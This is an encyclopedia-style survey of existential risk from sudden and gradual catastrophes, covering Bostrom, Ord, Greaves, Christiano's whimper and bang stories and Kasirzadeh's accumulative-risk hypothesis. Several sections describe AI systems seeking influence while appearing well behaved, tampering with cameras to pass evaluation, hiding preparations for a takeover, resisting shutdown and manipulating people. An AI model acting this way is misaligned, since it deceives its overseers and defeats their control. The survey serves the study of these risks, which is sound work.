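# Gradual and sudden ways of losing what humanity values, and when change counts as progress

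## What it means to lose what humanity values

Researchers who study existential risk examine how humanity could lose its future. Some losses would come suddenly, in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Others would take decades or centuries, as many small changes in technology, the economy and culture added up to a world far worse than the one people could have had. The field draws on moral philosophy, economics and, increasingly, research into artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about how much gradual and sudden losses have in common, and about how to tell a loss of values from an improvement in them.

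### Existential catastrophe and potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks*. He sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect them). Car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and, for the people who suffer it, terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to cut down its potential severely and for good. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that an endurable disaster may still be horrible.

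In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction, though many writers use "existential risk" for both. He includes three kinds of catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and an inescapable dystopia. Later in the book, he writes that all three involve lock-in, meaning that some bad feature of the world becomes stable for a very long time. For Ord, the destruction doesn't have to be total. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which he includes cases where some minor kinds of flourishing survive or a remote chance of recovery remains, and deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague.

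"Humanity" in these definitions does not mean the biological species. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* reports that Ord puts humans at the centre because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that he would extend the word to any new moral agents humans bring about. Bostrom likewise thinks it would not in itself be a catastrophe if distant descendants could no longer interbreed with people alive now.

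Defining existential catastrophe as extinction is simple, but it misses comparable losses that humanity survives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. On the simple definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But most of the damage came with the takeover, since after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that extinction must come eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so at most *premature* extinction could be the catastrophe. One of her examples of a comparable loss without extinction is a change of climate so extreme that the Earth can only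 ever support a small fraction of the people it could have supported.

Greaves considers three readings of humanity's "potential". The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. This fails because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 units, life under a permanent dictatorship is worth nothing, and a dictatorship arrives that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. The second reading is expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. If the free future was certain before, expected value has dropped from 100 to 1, which fits the ordinary judgment that something terrible has happened. The third reading is expected value on the assumption that humanity acts as well as it can from now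 on. Greaves rejects it, since many events are catastrophes precisely because people will not act well afterwards.

She concludes that claims about potential are really claims about expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed defining existential catastrophe in those terms, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Their definition has the odd consequence that humanity suffers two existential catastrophes if the dictatorship arrives and the small hope of escape later disappears.

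The expected-value reading also includes cases that most writers would want to exclude. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life goes on as before. The loss of value could equal that of extinction, even though the later future is unaffected. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because it requires the loss to be permanent.

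### Three things that can go missing

Suppose people agree that the future has lost most of its value. They may still have quite different losses in mind.

The plainest way to lose what humanity values is to lose the goods themselves, such as friendship, knowledge and happy lives. For example, a nuclear war might leave only scattered farming villages, whose people never rebuild an advanced civilisation because earlier generations have burnt the coal and oil that were easy to reach, a possibility that worries Bostrom. The villagers would still run their own affairs and prize learning as much as people do today, but most science and medicine would be gone for good, along with the billions of lives that would have followed. They would also have lost influence in one sense, because they could not rebuild. But writers on AI mostly use influence over what happens to mean a say in society's direction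 as against other people, institutions or machines, and nobody would have taken that from the villagers.

People can lose their influence without losing the other things they value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say over where civilisation goes. Machines might run the farms, courts and ministries well. People would have company, leisure and good schools, and would care about these as much as before. They might even keep their parliaments, since formal authority can outlast the power to change anything. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so dependence on machines would not be enough by itself.

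Another kind of loss is a loss of concern, in which people, or whoever replaces them, stop caring about the things in question. For example, a society of free and equal citizens might maintain its laboratories and archives because medicine depends on them, even though nobody still thinks knowledge is worth having for its own sake. The citizens still have the knowledge and could change course, but they don't want to. Some goods survive a loss of concern better than others. A library can outlast its owners' interest in it, but a friendship ends when the friends stop caring about each other, because that care is part of what friendship is.

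A small formal model helps to show why influence and concern need separate treatment. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies one person who takes advice from an AI system. It measures the person's disempowerment at time *t* as a difference:

$$Dis_t = V_{u_0}^{alone}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{beh}]$$

The first term is what the person could have attained at the outset with no adviser. The second is the expected value of how things go for the person at time *t*, given how the person and the adviser actually interact. Both terms measure value by *u*₀, the person's *initial* preferences. The paper analyses a mechanism that reduces what people can secure by their own choices while their aims stay the same. It leaves for future work the case it calls utility drift, in which people remain free to act but their aims change. That case is harder because, once the person's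 preferences have changed, someone has to decide whether to keep scoring the outcome by the old ones, and the formula doesn't help with that decision.

Real cases will often combine a change of concern with a loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines transcripts of people's conversations with AI assistants for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment, which includes value judgments that are not authentically the person's own. In one of its examples, a user is pressured without noticing it and ends a discussion convinced that human economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse. This looks like a change of concern because the user now has a different opinion about what matters. But the objection is about influence, because the user's own values did not produce the judgment. The objection would not apply if the user had reached the same opinion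 by weighing good arguments.

A whole culture can suffer all three losses at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AI systems make most of the culture, largely for one another, and it evolves faster than people can follow. Systems of manipulation reliably override human judgment and values, and people become consumers of a culture they no longer help to create. In that scenario people have lost their say, much of what they cared about is gone, and outside systems control what they care about. The scenario is frightening partly because it combines these losses, which also makes it poor evidence of how bad any one of them would be alone.

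### Some terms from the study of AI

Much of the recent writing on gradual loss concerns AI, so a few AI terms recur. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do, though writers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. A *superintelligence* would be far better than people at practically all of that work. *Alignment* is the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Bostrom's example of failure is a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked.

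A *structural risk* arises from incentives and how society is arranged, rather than from an accident or misuse by any one actor. If every firm must replace its staff with machines because its rivals are doing so, the result may be something no firm wanted and no single firm could have prevented.

*Value change* is the neutral term for any change in what people, or their successors, care about. *Value drift* is value change that no one chose and that no reason or argument explains. If an argument about animal suffering persuades a woman to give up meat, her values have changed but haven't drifted. If a country grows more devout over two centuries only because devout families have more children, its values have drifted, which could be for the better or the worse.

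### Speed, and the standard of loss

Two questions recur throughout this subject: whether the speed of a loss matters, and by what standard a change counts as a loss.

Neither Bostrom's general definition of existential catastrophe nor Ord's mentions speed, so a slow loss can fully qualify. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that discussions tend to picture short events with visible destruction, but the definitions require neither. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity's potential is destroyed. For climate change, that could be the point of no return, long before the disaster itself. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which may ruin the child's prospects even though nobody suffers that day. Speed may still matter in other ways, for instance by affecting whether people notice the loss while they can still stop it.

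Definitions of existential disaster need a standard for what is desirable. Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes. One of them, which he calls "shrieks", consists of futures where a technologically advanced successor to present humanity arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. He concedes that nobody can tell which futures belong in this class without knowing what is desirable. He points out that if a large part of what makes the future desirable is that people now alive get to see it, then a smooth passage to a splendid civilisation eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died before it came. Bostrom says he will not try to settle whether "desirable" should have that meaning.

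Describing the bad outcomes in neutral words would only partly avoid the problem. Greaves finds only one kind of existing definition that uses no evaluative terms, the kind that mentions only premature extinction. It is too narrow, for the reasons already given. It also doesn't remove the need for a value judgment, since people disagree about whether extinction would be bad. If the goodness of the future is the sum of everyone's welfare, early extinction is probably an enormous loss. It might not be a loss on views that give great priority to preventing suffering, or that give heavy weight to the harm humans do to other animals. People with different values could therefore agree on which events a neutral definition covers and still disagree about whether those events matter.

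Loss of influence raises the same difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that whether a shift of power to machines is grave enough to count depends on normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they serve. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever "we" care about and want in the world. This is a reasonable working definition, but it depends entirely on who "we" are, and people in different centuries have cared about different things.

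Critics have argued that the field filled this gap too quickly. *Democratising Risk* objects that the field's popular definitions assume a techno-utopian view of what is valuable. The objection has some merit. Bostrom counts a stable world government that permanently keeps humanity from reaching a "posthuman" level as an existential disaster, and Ord says that permanently giving up further technological progress would also qualify, *if* humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. Readers who think a contented civilisation with modest technology could do well for a million years will not accept that such a future has lost most of its value. Better forecasting would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what humanity should aim for.

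Ord gives examples of a "desired dystopia", in which the inhabitants have what they wanted. In one, people deliberately replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines cannot feel. In another, the world never recognises some serious form of injustice and so perpetuates it. To call these worlds catastrophes, one needs a standard that the inhabitants do not apply and a reason to think it better than theirs.

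Bostrom's partial answer is that some futures, such as one that reflects the whims of a single all-powerful egoist, would be terrible on most reasonable views of what is desirable. That seems right, and it covers many of the sudden cases. It helps less when people have gradually stopped caring about something, because the later generation's view may be reasonable too. Citizens who no longer value knowledge for its own sake could say their ancestors overrated it, much as many people now say their own ancestors overrated family honour.

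## How writers divide sudden from gradual losses

Writers on existential risk classify catastrophes in several ways. Speed is a criterion in some of these schemes but not in others, so the same case can count as sudden for one writer and gradual for another. Identifying the criteria each writer used clears up much of the confusion.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The names echo the T. S. Eliot poem in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang. Three of the definitions depend on whether humanity reaches what he calls posthumanity, a successor civilisation with abilities far beyond those of people today.

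In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, caused by an accident or a deliberate act. One of Bostrom's examples is an asteroid strike. He thinks the asteroid would have to be more than a kilometre across to kill everyone, and probably three to ten kilometres. By the estimate he gives, an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half million years.

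In a *crunch*, human life continues but humanity never becomes posthuman. For example, a fundamentalist movement might come to dominate the world, use advanced surveillance to protect its government from revolt, and permanently stop technological progress.

Bostrom's example of a *shriek*, a posthuman future that falls far short of what was desirable, begins with an *upload*, a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. If the upload can make itself cleverer, and each improvement makes the next one easier, it might become superhuman while everybody else stays much the same. It could then stop anyone else from uploading, and the world would come to reflect the wishes of a single egoist.

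In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises but develops in a direction that gradually and irrevocably destroys all or nearly all of what people value. One of Bostrom's examples is a race to colonise space, in which colonists who use all their resources to send out more probes crowd out those who keep some for other purposes. The loss might take a very long time, but he thinks it matters for policy now because near-term choices may decide whether such a race begins, and it may be impossible to stop afterwards.

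Only the definitions of bangs and whimpers mention speed. A crunch could follow a brief nuclear war or develop gradually as technological progress stalled. The classes also overlap in their causes. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang, if it kills everyone, and a shriek, if it takes over and pursues its faulty goals.

The scheme also has no class for slow extinction at humanity's present stage, such as people having fewer and fewer children until nobody is left. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility among the hazards he left off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely. But such a loss couldn't be a bang however likely it was, because it isn't sudden. It isn't a crunch, because human life doesn't continue, and it can't be a shriek or a whimper unless posthumanity has already arrived.

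Bostrom's classification of alien conquest as a whimper is odder. He imagines that humanity has spread across many galaxies when it meets a hostile civilisation with much better technology, which sets about conquering it. His reason is that conquering so large a civilisation would take a long time. The case is not like a whimper in any other way. The victims' civilisation has not evolved in a bad direction, and their values may still be good when the attack begins.

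He adds a variant in which the aliens' physics experiments destabilise the vacuum of space, which would create a bubble that expands at the speed of light and tears all matter apart. He also lists this bubble among his bangs, with a human-run particle accelerator as the trigger. In both cases the bubble would destroy each inhabited planet in a fraction of a second. He classes the two events differently only because the later civilisation occupies more space.

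### Sorting by how things end

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom dropped speed from his classification and defined four categories using the idea of *technological maturity*, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could achieve. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

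These classes depend on how far humanity gets and what becomes of it. A fatal decline in fertility now counts as human extinction, just as a fatal asteroid strike does. The alien conquest counts as subsequent ruination if it befalls a mature civilisation with good prospects, even if it takes only a week. The revised scheme is tidier, but it doesn't show whether there will be time to respond.

Ord also sorts losses by the outcome they lock in, which can be extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. In a dystopia, civilisation survives in a form that Ord says has "little or no value". He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants, and it might come about if competition forced everyone into it. In an *enforced* dystopia, some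 people impose the world they want on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A *desired* dystopia is one that most people want, such as a world in which people happily replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

People could reach any of these worlds quickly or slowly. A regime like Orwell's might seize power in a week or grow out of thirty years of emergency laws.

One of Ord's remarks does seem to commit him to the view that existential catastrophes are sudden. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as understanding a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not as several events whose harms are catastrophic only when added together. She reads this as endorsing the conventional picture, in which AI destroys humanity's prospects abruptly, and contrasts it with one in which many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger makes it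 collapse.

The remark supports the conventional picture less than it first appears to. In the same passage, Ord calls the catastrophe the point where humanity failed, and a slow process such as climate change can also have such a point. But Ord's account does require that there be one. If a society's chance of recovery fell by a percentage point every year for a century, it would be hard to identify any single year as decisive.

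### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also used the terms "whimper" and "bang" in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought that failure would probably not match the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He told two stories about a world that uses AI widely but has not solved the alignment problem, which he calls *intent alignment*.

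Part I, which he labels "going out with a whimper", concerns measurement. In *machine learning*, the method behind modern AI, a computer tries many variations of a program and keeps the changes that raise its score. This works well for goals that people can measure quickly. If a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice, she can test a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. If she wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, she has no quick way to score whether she has helped. Likewise, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and people's stated satisfaction with life is easier to measure than whether they are living good lives.

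Institutions already favor what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this bias, since it can search through vastly more strategies than people can. Companies treat profit as a sign that they are giving customers something of value. With enough optimization, most of their profit would eventually come from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. If investors tried to do some good with the money, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. Legislation would appear to solve problems, while people became less able to see what the problems were.

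For a while people would notice such failures, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the system became more complicated, the repairs would become too hard for people to work out unaided. They would have to hand that job to machine learning as well, which would again optimize for something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, would oppose attempts at large-scale reform.

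Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Intellectuals could reasonably disagree about whether the new systems' purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Some states might slow the change, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually people would lose any real ability to influence their society's direction.

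Part II describes the sudden loss, or "bang". It starts with what Christiano calls influence-seeking patterns, which tend to expand their own influence. Examples include an organism, a corrupt bureaucracy and a company obsessed with growth. Machine learning searches through huge numbers of possible programs. If it finds one that understands the world well and seeks influence, that program will do well in training, because doing so is a good way to obtain influence. Its score would then look just like that of a program with the intended goal.

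Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find programs that seek influence. He worries partly because influence is useful for a great many goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes programs a little at a time, so a program might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to help its score. This only partly reassures him, because the program might still understand the goal imperfectly when it became that sophisticated. Training could then raise its score just as well by making it seek influence a little more as by improving its understanding. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

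Systems that seek influence would also be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Weeding these systems out depends on inspectors understanding something that the systems don't. Once AI reasons better than people, the inspectors will have to be automated, and they may seek influence too.

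In the early years such systems would be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail alarmingly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People might become so good at stopping small failures that no medium-sized failure would occur to warn them. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the systems would gain more by preparing to hold influence after a collapse than by continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might set off the first failures. Each failure would make conditions less familiar to the remaining systems and cause more of them to fail. Christiano expects a lot of obvious destruction and no chance to correct course afterwards.

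He also describes a version with no overt catastrophe. One day military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response has to go through the same automated institutions, and it fails too.

The destruction in Christiano's bang may therefore take days, but it follows years in which the systems gain influence and people lose the ability to do without them. He also sees no clear line between his two stories, because an outsider may be unable to tell a system that is pursuing a bad measure from one that has stopped pursuing the measure. The same society could go through the whimper first and then the bang.

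### The dispute over how slow the slow story is

Christiano published the piece on LessWrong, an online forum. In the comments, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that the wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world in these stories. He argued that by the time the stories take place, any effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would command a force that people could not resist. As evidence that readers were misled, he cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which described the first story as being about human irrelevance, not precisely extinction.

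Christiano agreed that he had failed to convey the end state, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He had kept the armies in the background partly because he expected failure to come soon after it became possible, before machines could beat a united humanity in open war. Readers who pictured the war might conclude that unity would save them. He also thought that, in Part I, engineers could probably build systems that avoided killing people, for example by training a system to take only actions that it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable.

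Shulman replied that Christiano's own earlier work described how an AI could pass such a test by tampering with the cameras. Christiano answered that most plausible routes to tampering would go through stages with visible hints of it, which a weaker AI could catch. He expected this defence to fail eventually, though quite late. He also suggested that he and Shulman might be starting from different odds. He thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe, so the failures he found realistic were near misses, whereas someone who expects things to go badly will find total failures more realistic.

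Christiano's most important concession was that Part I was "misleading" about duration, because he expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before an explosive acceleration of technology. The period he had described might come about a year before an outright robot takeover. He remarked that if humanity's successors have enclosed the sun in solar collectors by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on that period because it was the last in which people could still have done something.

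Shulman doubted that the intermediate period could last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse much of the manipulation. If they could no longer reverse it, the loss of control would continue until it was nearly total. The only stable mixture he could imagine was a patchwork of countries, some controlled by humans and others by their machines.

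Shulman's argument is strong if people can see that they are being manipulated. In Part I, they mostly can't, because the measures they would check have all been improving. Fairly well-aligned AI might tell them, but whether they would believe it and act together is partly a political question, which the exchange does not settle. Christiano's concession changes what his whimper scenario is evidence for. A loss that takes a year has many steps and no obvious turning point, but it would be over before most legislatures could respond.

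Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought the two stories left out too much. For example, groups of people might leave to colonise space with their AIs' help and each build its own version of utopia, some of which would be terrible. Christiano replied that this was a different problem from intent alignment. Humanity could still lose most of the future's value this way, even if every AI did what its users wanted.

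### Accident, misuse and structure

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe sort risks by cause in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observe that people usually divide the dangers of AI into *accidents*, where a system does something its makers didn't intend, and *misuse*, where someone uses a system to do harm. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on the person or machine that took it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a *structural* perspective to cover the structural risks defined earlier.

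Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. Some historians argue that railways helped to cause the war by giving an advantage to whichever country mobilised its army first. Railways could have this effect without malfunctioning or being misused, since moving troops was one of their intended uses.

Structural causes can lead to sudden losses, and misuse can lead to gradual ones. In the railway example, the pressures built up over decades, but the war broke out within weeks. A ruler might misuse surveillance to weaken the opposition a little each year, with a clear aim throughout. Christiano's Part I fits the structural description well, because firms and states adopt the new systems to keep up with their rivals. Part II is an accident in this vocabulary, because nobody intends to build influence-seeking systems, but competition is part of the reason people come to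 depend on them.

### Five questions inside one distinction

When people contrast gradual with sudden losses, they may have any of these questions in mind:

1. How fast does the damage come?
2. How fast do people lose the power to correct it?
3. Does anyone intend it?
4. Do people notice while it is happening?
5. What is the world like at the end?

In the stereotype of a sudden catastrophe, someone or something attacks, everyone sees it, and humanity soon dies. The stereotype of a gradual catastrophe is the opposite, with no attacker, no general awareness of the loss, and no quick extinction. Actual cases mix these features freely.

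| Case | Damage | Power to correct it | Intended? | Noticed? | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Fast | Ends when it is too late to deflect the asteroid | No | Perhaps years ahead, perhaps never | Extinction |
| Hidden AI takeover, prepared slowly | Fast | Drains away over years | By the AI systems, not by their makers | Only at the end | Humans lose control and may die out |
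| Bostrom's alien conquest | Very slow | Gone once the stronger side attacks | Yes, by the aliens | Yes | Civilisation conquered or destroyed |
| Christiano's Part I | Slow, in many steps | Drains away with the damage | No | Dimly, and people dispute it | People survive without influence |
| Coup by a stable world dictatorship | Continues for centuries | Gone within days | Yes, by the rulers | Yes | Enforced dystopia |
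| Falling birth rates | Slow | Lasts for generations | No | Yes, in every census | Extinction |

The asteroid and the hidden takeover both do their damage suddenly, but they call for different precautions. Astronomers can search the sky for asteroids, and Bostrom thinks people would have a good chance of diverting one with a nuclear bomb if they saw it in time. To prevent a hidden takeover, people have to act while the systems are still useful, seem harmless and have done little damage.

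The alien conquest and Christiano's Part I are both gradual, but they have little else in common. The aliens' victims know what is happening, and may know for thousands of years, but they cannot stop it. In Part I, people could stop the loss for quite some time if they agreed that something was wrong. The argument that gradual losses are dangerous because nobody notices them applies to Part I, but not to the alien conquest or to falling birth rates, which governments can measure.

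The coup, like the surveillance regime that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine, shows why the second question should be treated separately from the first. In Bostrom's colonisation race, too, the decision may come at the start and the losses may be spread over a very long time.

The terms "sudden" and "gradual" are clearest when they describe only the damage. On a *sudden path*, most of the damage comes in one short event. On a *gradual path*, the loss builds up through many steps, none of them catastrophic alone. These definitions don't specify what counts as short. Bostrom's aliens need ages because their victims are spread across galaxies, while Christiano's whimper might fit into a year because machines do most of the work. For anyone hoping to prevent a loss, it is useful to compare how long the loss takes with how long people need to notice it, agree about it and act. A year would be plenty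 of time for a company to withdraw a faulty product, but far too little for two hundred governments to negotiate a treaty.

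## One decisive event, or many small harms before a collapse

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh sets out two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the existential risk from a superintelligent system lies in possible "abrupt large-scale events" that either make humanity extinct or cause "an unrecoverable decline in its potential". Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, which covers AI of any strength, existential risk results from a series of "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that add up. They gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

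The hypotheses differ in mechanism as well as speed. On the decisive route, a single system causes the trouble, its influence reaches almost every part of society, and nothing counteracts it. On the accumulative route, many systems each disturb one part of society, such as the labour market or the news, and the disturbances worsen one another when they interact. Some cases fit neither hypothesis. A terrorist might use a fairly ordinary AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone within months, or a superintelligence might take a century to displace people. Kasirzadeh allows that there may be routes other than her two.

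In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes decisive risks as the work of agents with centralised control over the means of destruction, as some governments have over nuclear weapons. This is narrower than the original definition, which requires only that the event be abrupt and large.

### The decisive argument

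Versions of the decisive argument vary, but most of them need four claims:

1. Someone builds an AI system far more capable than people.
2. Its goals differ from theirs.
3. It gains an advantage large enough to act on.
4. People get no second chance.

The mathematician I. J. Good was worrying about "ultraintelligent machines" in the 1960s. One reason to expect such a machine to pull far ahead of people is that it could use more computing power to find ways of acquiring still more. Kasirzadeh points out that the decisive scenario has no limit like the one on predators, which stop multiplying when they run short of prey. A sceptic can reply that each improvement might be harder than the last, or that chips and electricity would run short. The machine might then become cleverer than people but remain under their control.

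The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily want good things. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis does not show that bad goals are likely. That requires an account of how people will build these systems, such as Christiano's worry that training will favour systems that seek influence. Someone who expects training to produce roughly the goals that developers intended can accept the thesis and still reject the conclusion that bad goals are likely.

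Different goals don't necessarily lead to conflict. The usual reason to expect conflict is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals call for some of the same means. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that stays switched on and controls a lot of resources. The paperclip maker would therefore try to stop people from turning it off, and it could use the atoms in their bodies as raw material.

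That gives the machine a motive, but the scenario also assumes that it can reach everything that matters, from factories to power grids. Breaking into a few computers would not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face in an attack that lasted five days, going by the dates in Fortune (2026). It was sudden but local and recoverable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

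The fourth claim makes the argument especially alarming. Engineers normally learn from failure, so when one bridge collapses, they build better ones. After a decisive catastrophe, the people who would have learned from it are dead or powerless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose informal writing developed much of the decisive view, argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill everyone even if it bore them no malice, because survivors might build a second superintelligence that could rival it.

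Critics answer that people will have had plenty of practice on weaker systems. In the discussion under *The Problem*, a statement of the decisive case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a commenter argued that the world would be different by then because it would already contain AIs of roughly human ability. A defender of the piece agreed that slow progress would give a better chance to *control* research, which aims to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they have bad goals. But the defender doubted that this would be enough, because the work might be too hurried and sloppy to save anyone.

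The argument needs all four claims to be true. If someone gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%, which would still be an enormous risk. An objection that somewhat lowers one of these probabilities therefore doesn't make the argument unimportant, but an objection that brings one close to zero does.

### Slow preparation for a fast disaster

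A clever machine would presumably choose a surer way to win over a faster one, so it might spend years on its plans. That seems to give people time to notice and respond.

Yudkowsky replies that a "slow" disaster of this kind would be hidden preparation for a fast one. The machine would conceal every hostile step while it raised its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. It would act when further certainty was no longer worth the delay, or sooner if it expected a rival to appear. People would notice nothing until everyone died within a few seconds. They would already have lost their chance to prevent it, perhaps long before.

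He does think there might be a warning. A less sophisticated AI might work out that it could achieve more by taking over, without yet realising that it should hide this, and he puts the chance of that above 50%. But he expects its developers to train away the visible plotting and then take its absence as proof that they have solved the problem. A cautious developer who caught a system plotting could instead stop using it and tell everyone else, so he and the optimists disagree at least as much about how companies will behave as about how AI will.

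The reply shows that a machine could prepare slowly without giving people gradual warning. As in Christiano's second story, good behaviour would be weak evidence of good intentions, so people would need something better, such as a way to inspect how the system works inside. However, the machine would have to fool other AI systems as well as people for as long as it was preparing.

### How small harms could add up

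Several writers had worried about slower routes to catastrophe before Kasirzadeh did. Karin Kuhlemann (2019) wrote about catastrophic risks that creep up on people. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complained that researchers concentrated on single events that would kill everyone directly. They borrowed a way of thinking from the study of ordinary disasters:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

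The *hazard* is the outside source of danger, the *vulnerability* is the weakness that makes people likely to succumb to it, and the *exposure* is how much contact there is between the two. If someone attacks a power grid, the attack is the hazard, hospitals' lack of generators is a vulnerability, and the number of hospitals on that grid is part of the exposure. Risk is the product of all three, so a government that could do nothing about the attackers could still halve the risk by halving either the vulnerability or the exposure.

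AI can affect all three at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same surveillance could help a totalitarian regime find its opponents. It could also reveal where countries hide their nuclear weapons, making those weapons easier to destroy and nuclear deterrence less stable.

Kasirzadeh describes how trouble can grow in four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another:

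1. *Perturbation.* Something fairly small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. *Propagation.* The trouble spreads along existing connections. Other programs may rely on the faulty model, or trading systems may react automatically to a mistaken trade.
3. *Cascade.* The effects grow as they spread. One failure overloads its neighbours, or an error returns to the system that produced it and goes round again, larger each time.
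4. *Transition.* Past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly, like glass that withstands more and more pressure until it shatters.

She applies the stages to the economy, politics and the armed forces, which also affect one another. For instance, automation might widen inequality because people who already have money are best placed to profit from it.

### The MISTER scenario

Her main illustration is an invented future that she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, AI assistants help make people's decisions, and mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals steal identities through household devices, and networks of hijacked devices attack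 power grids. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves in case someone is listening. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Universal basic income has proved inadequate, partly because companies resist the taxes that would fund it.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets collapse, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided and distrustful to restore order together. Small errors in AI systems grow serious and spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments have too many emergencies of their own to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

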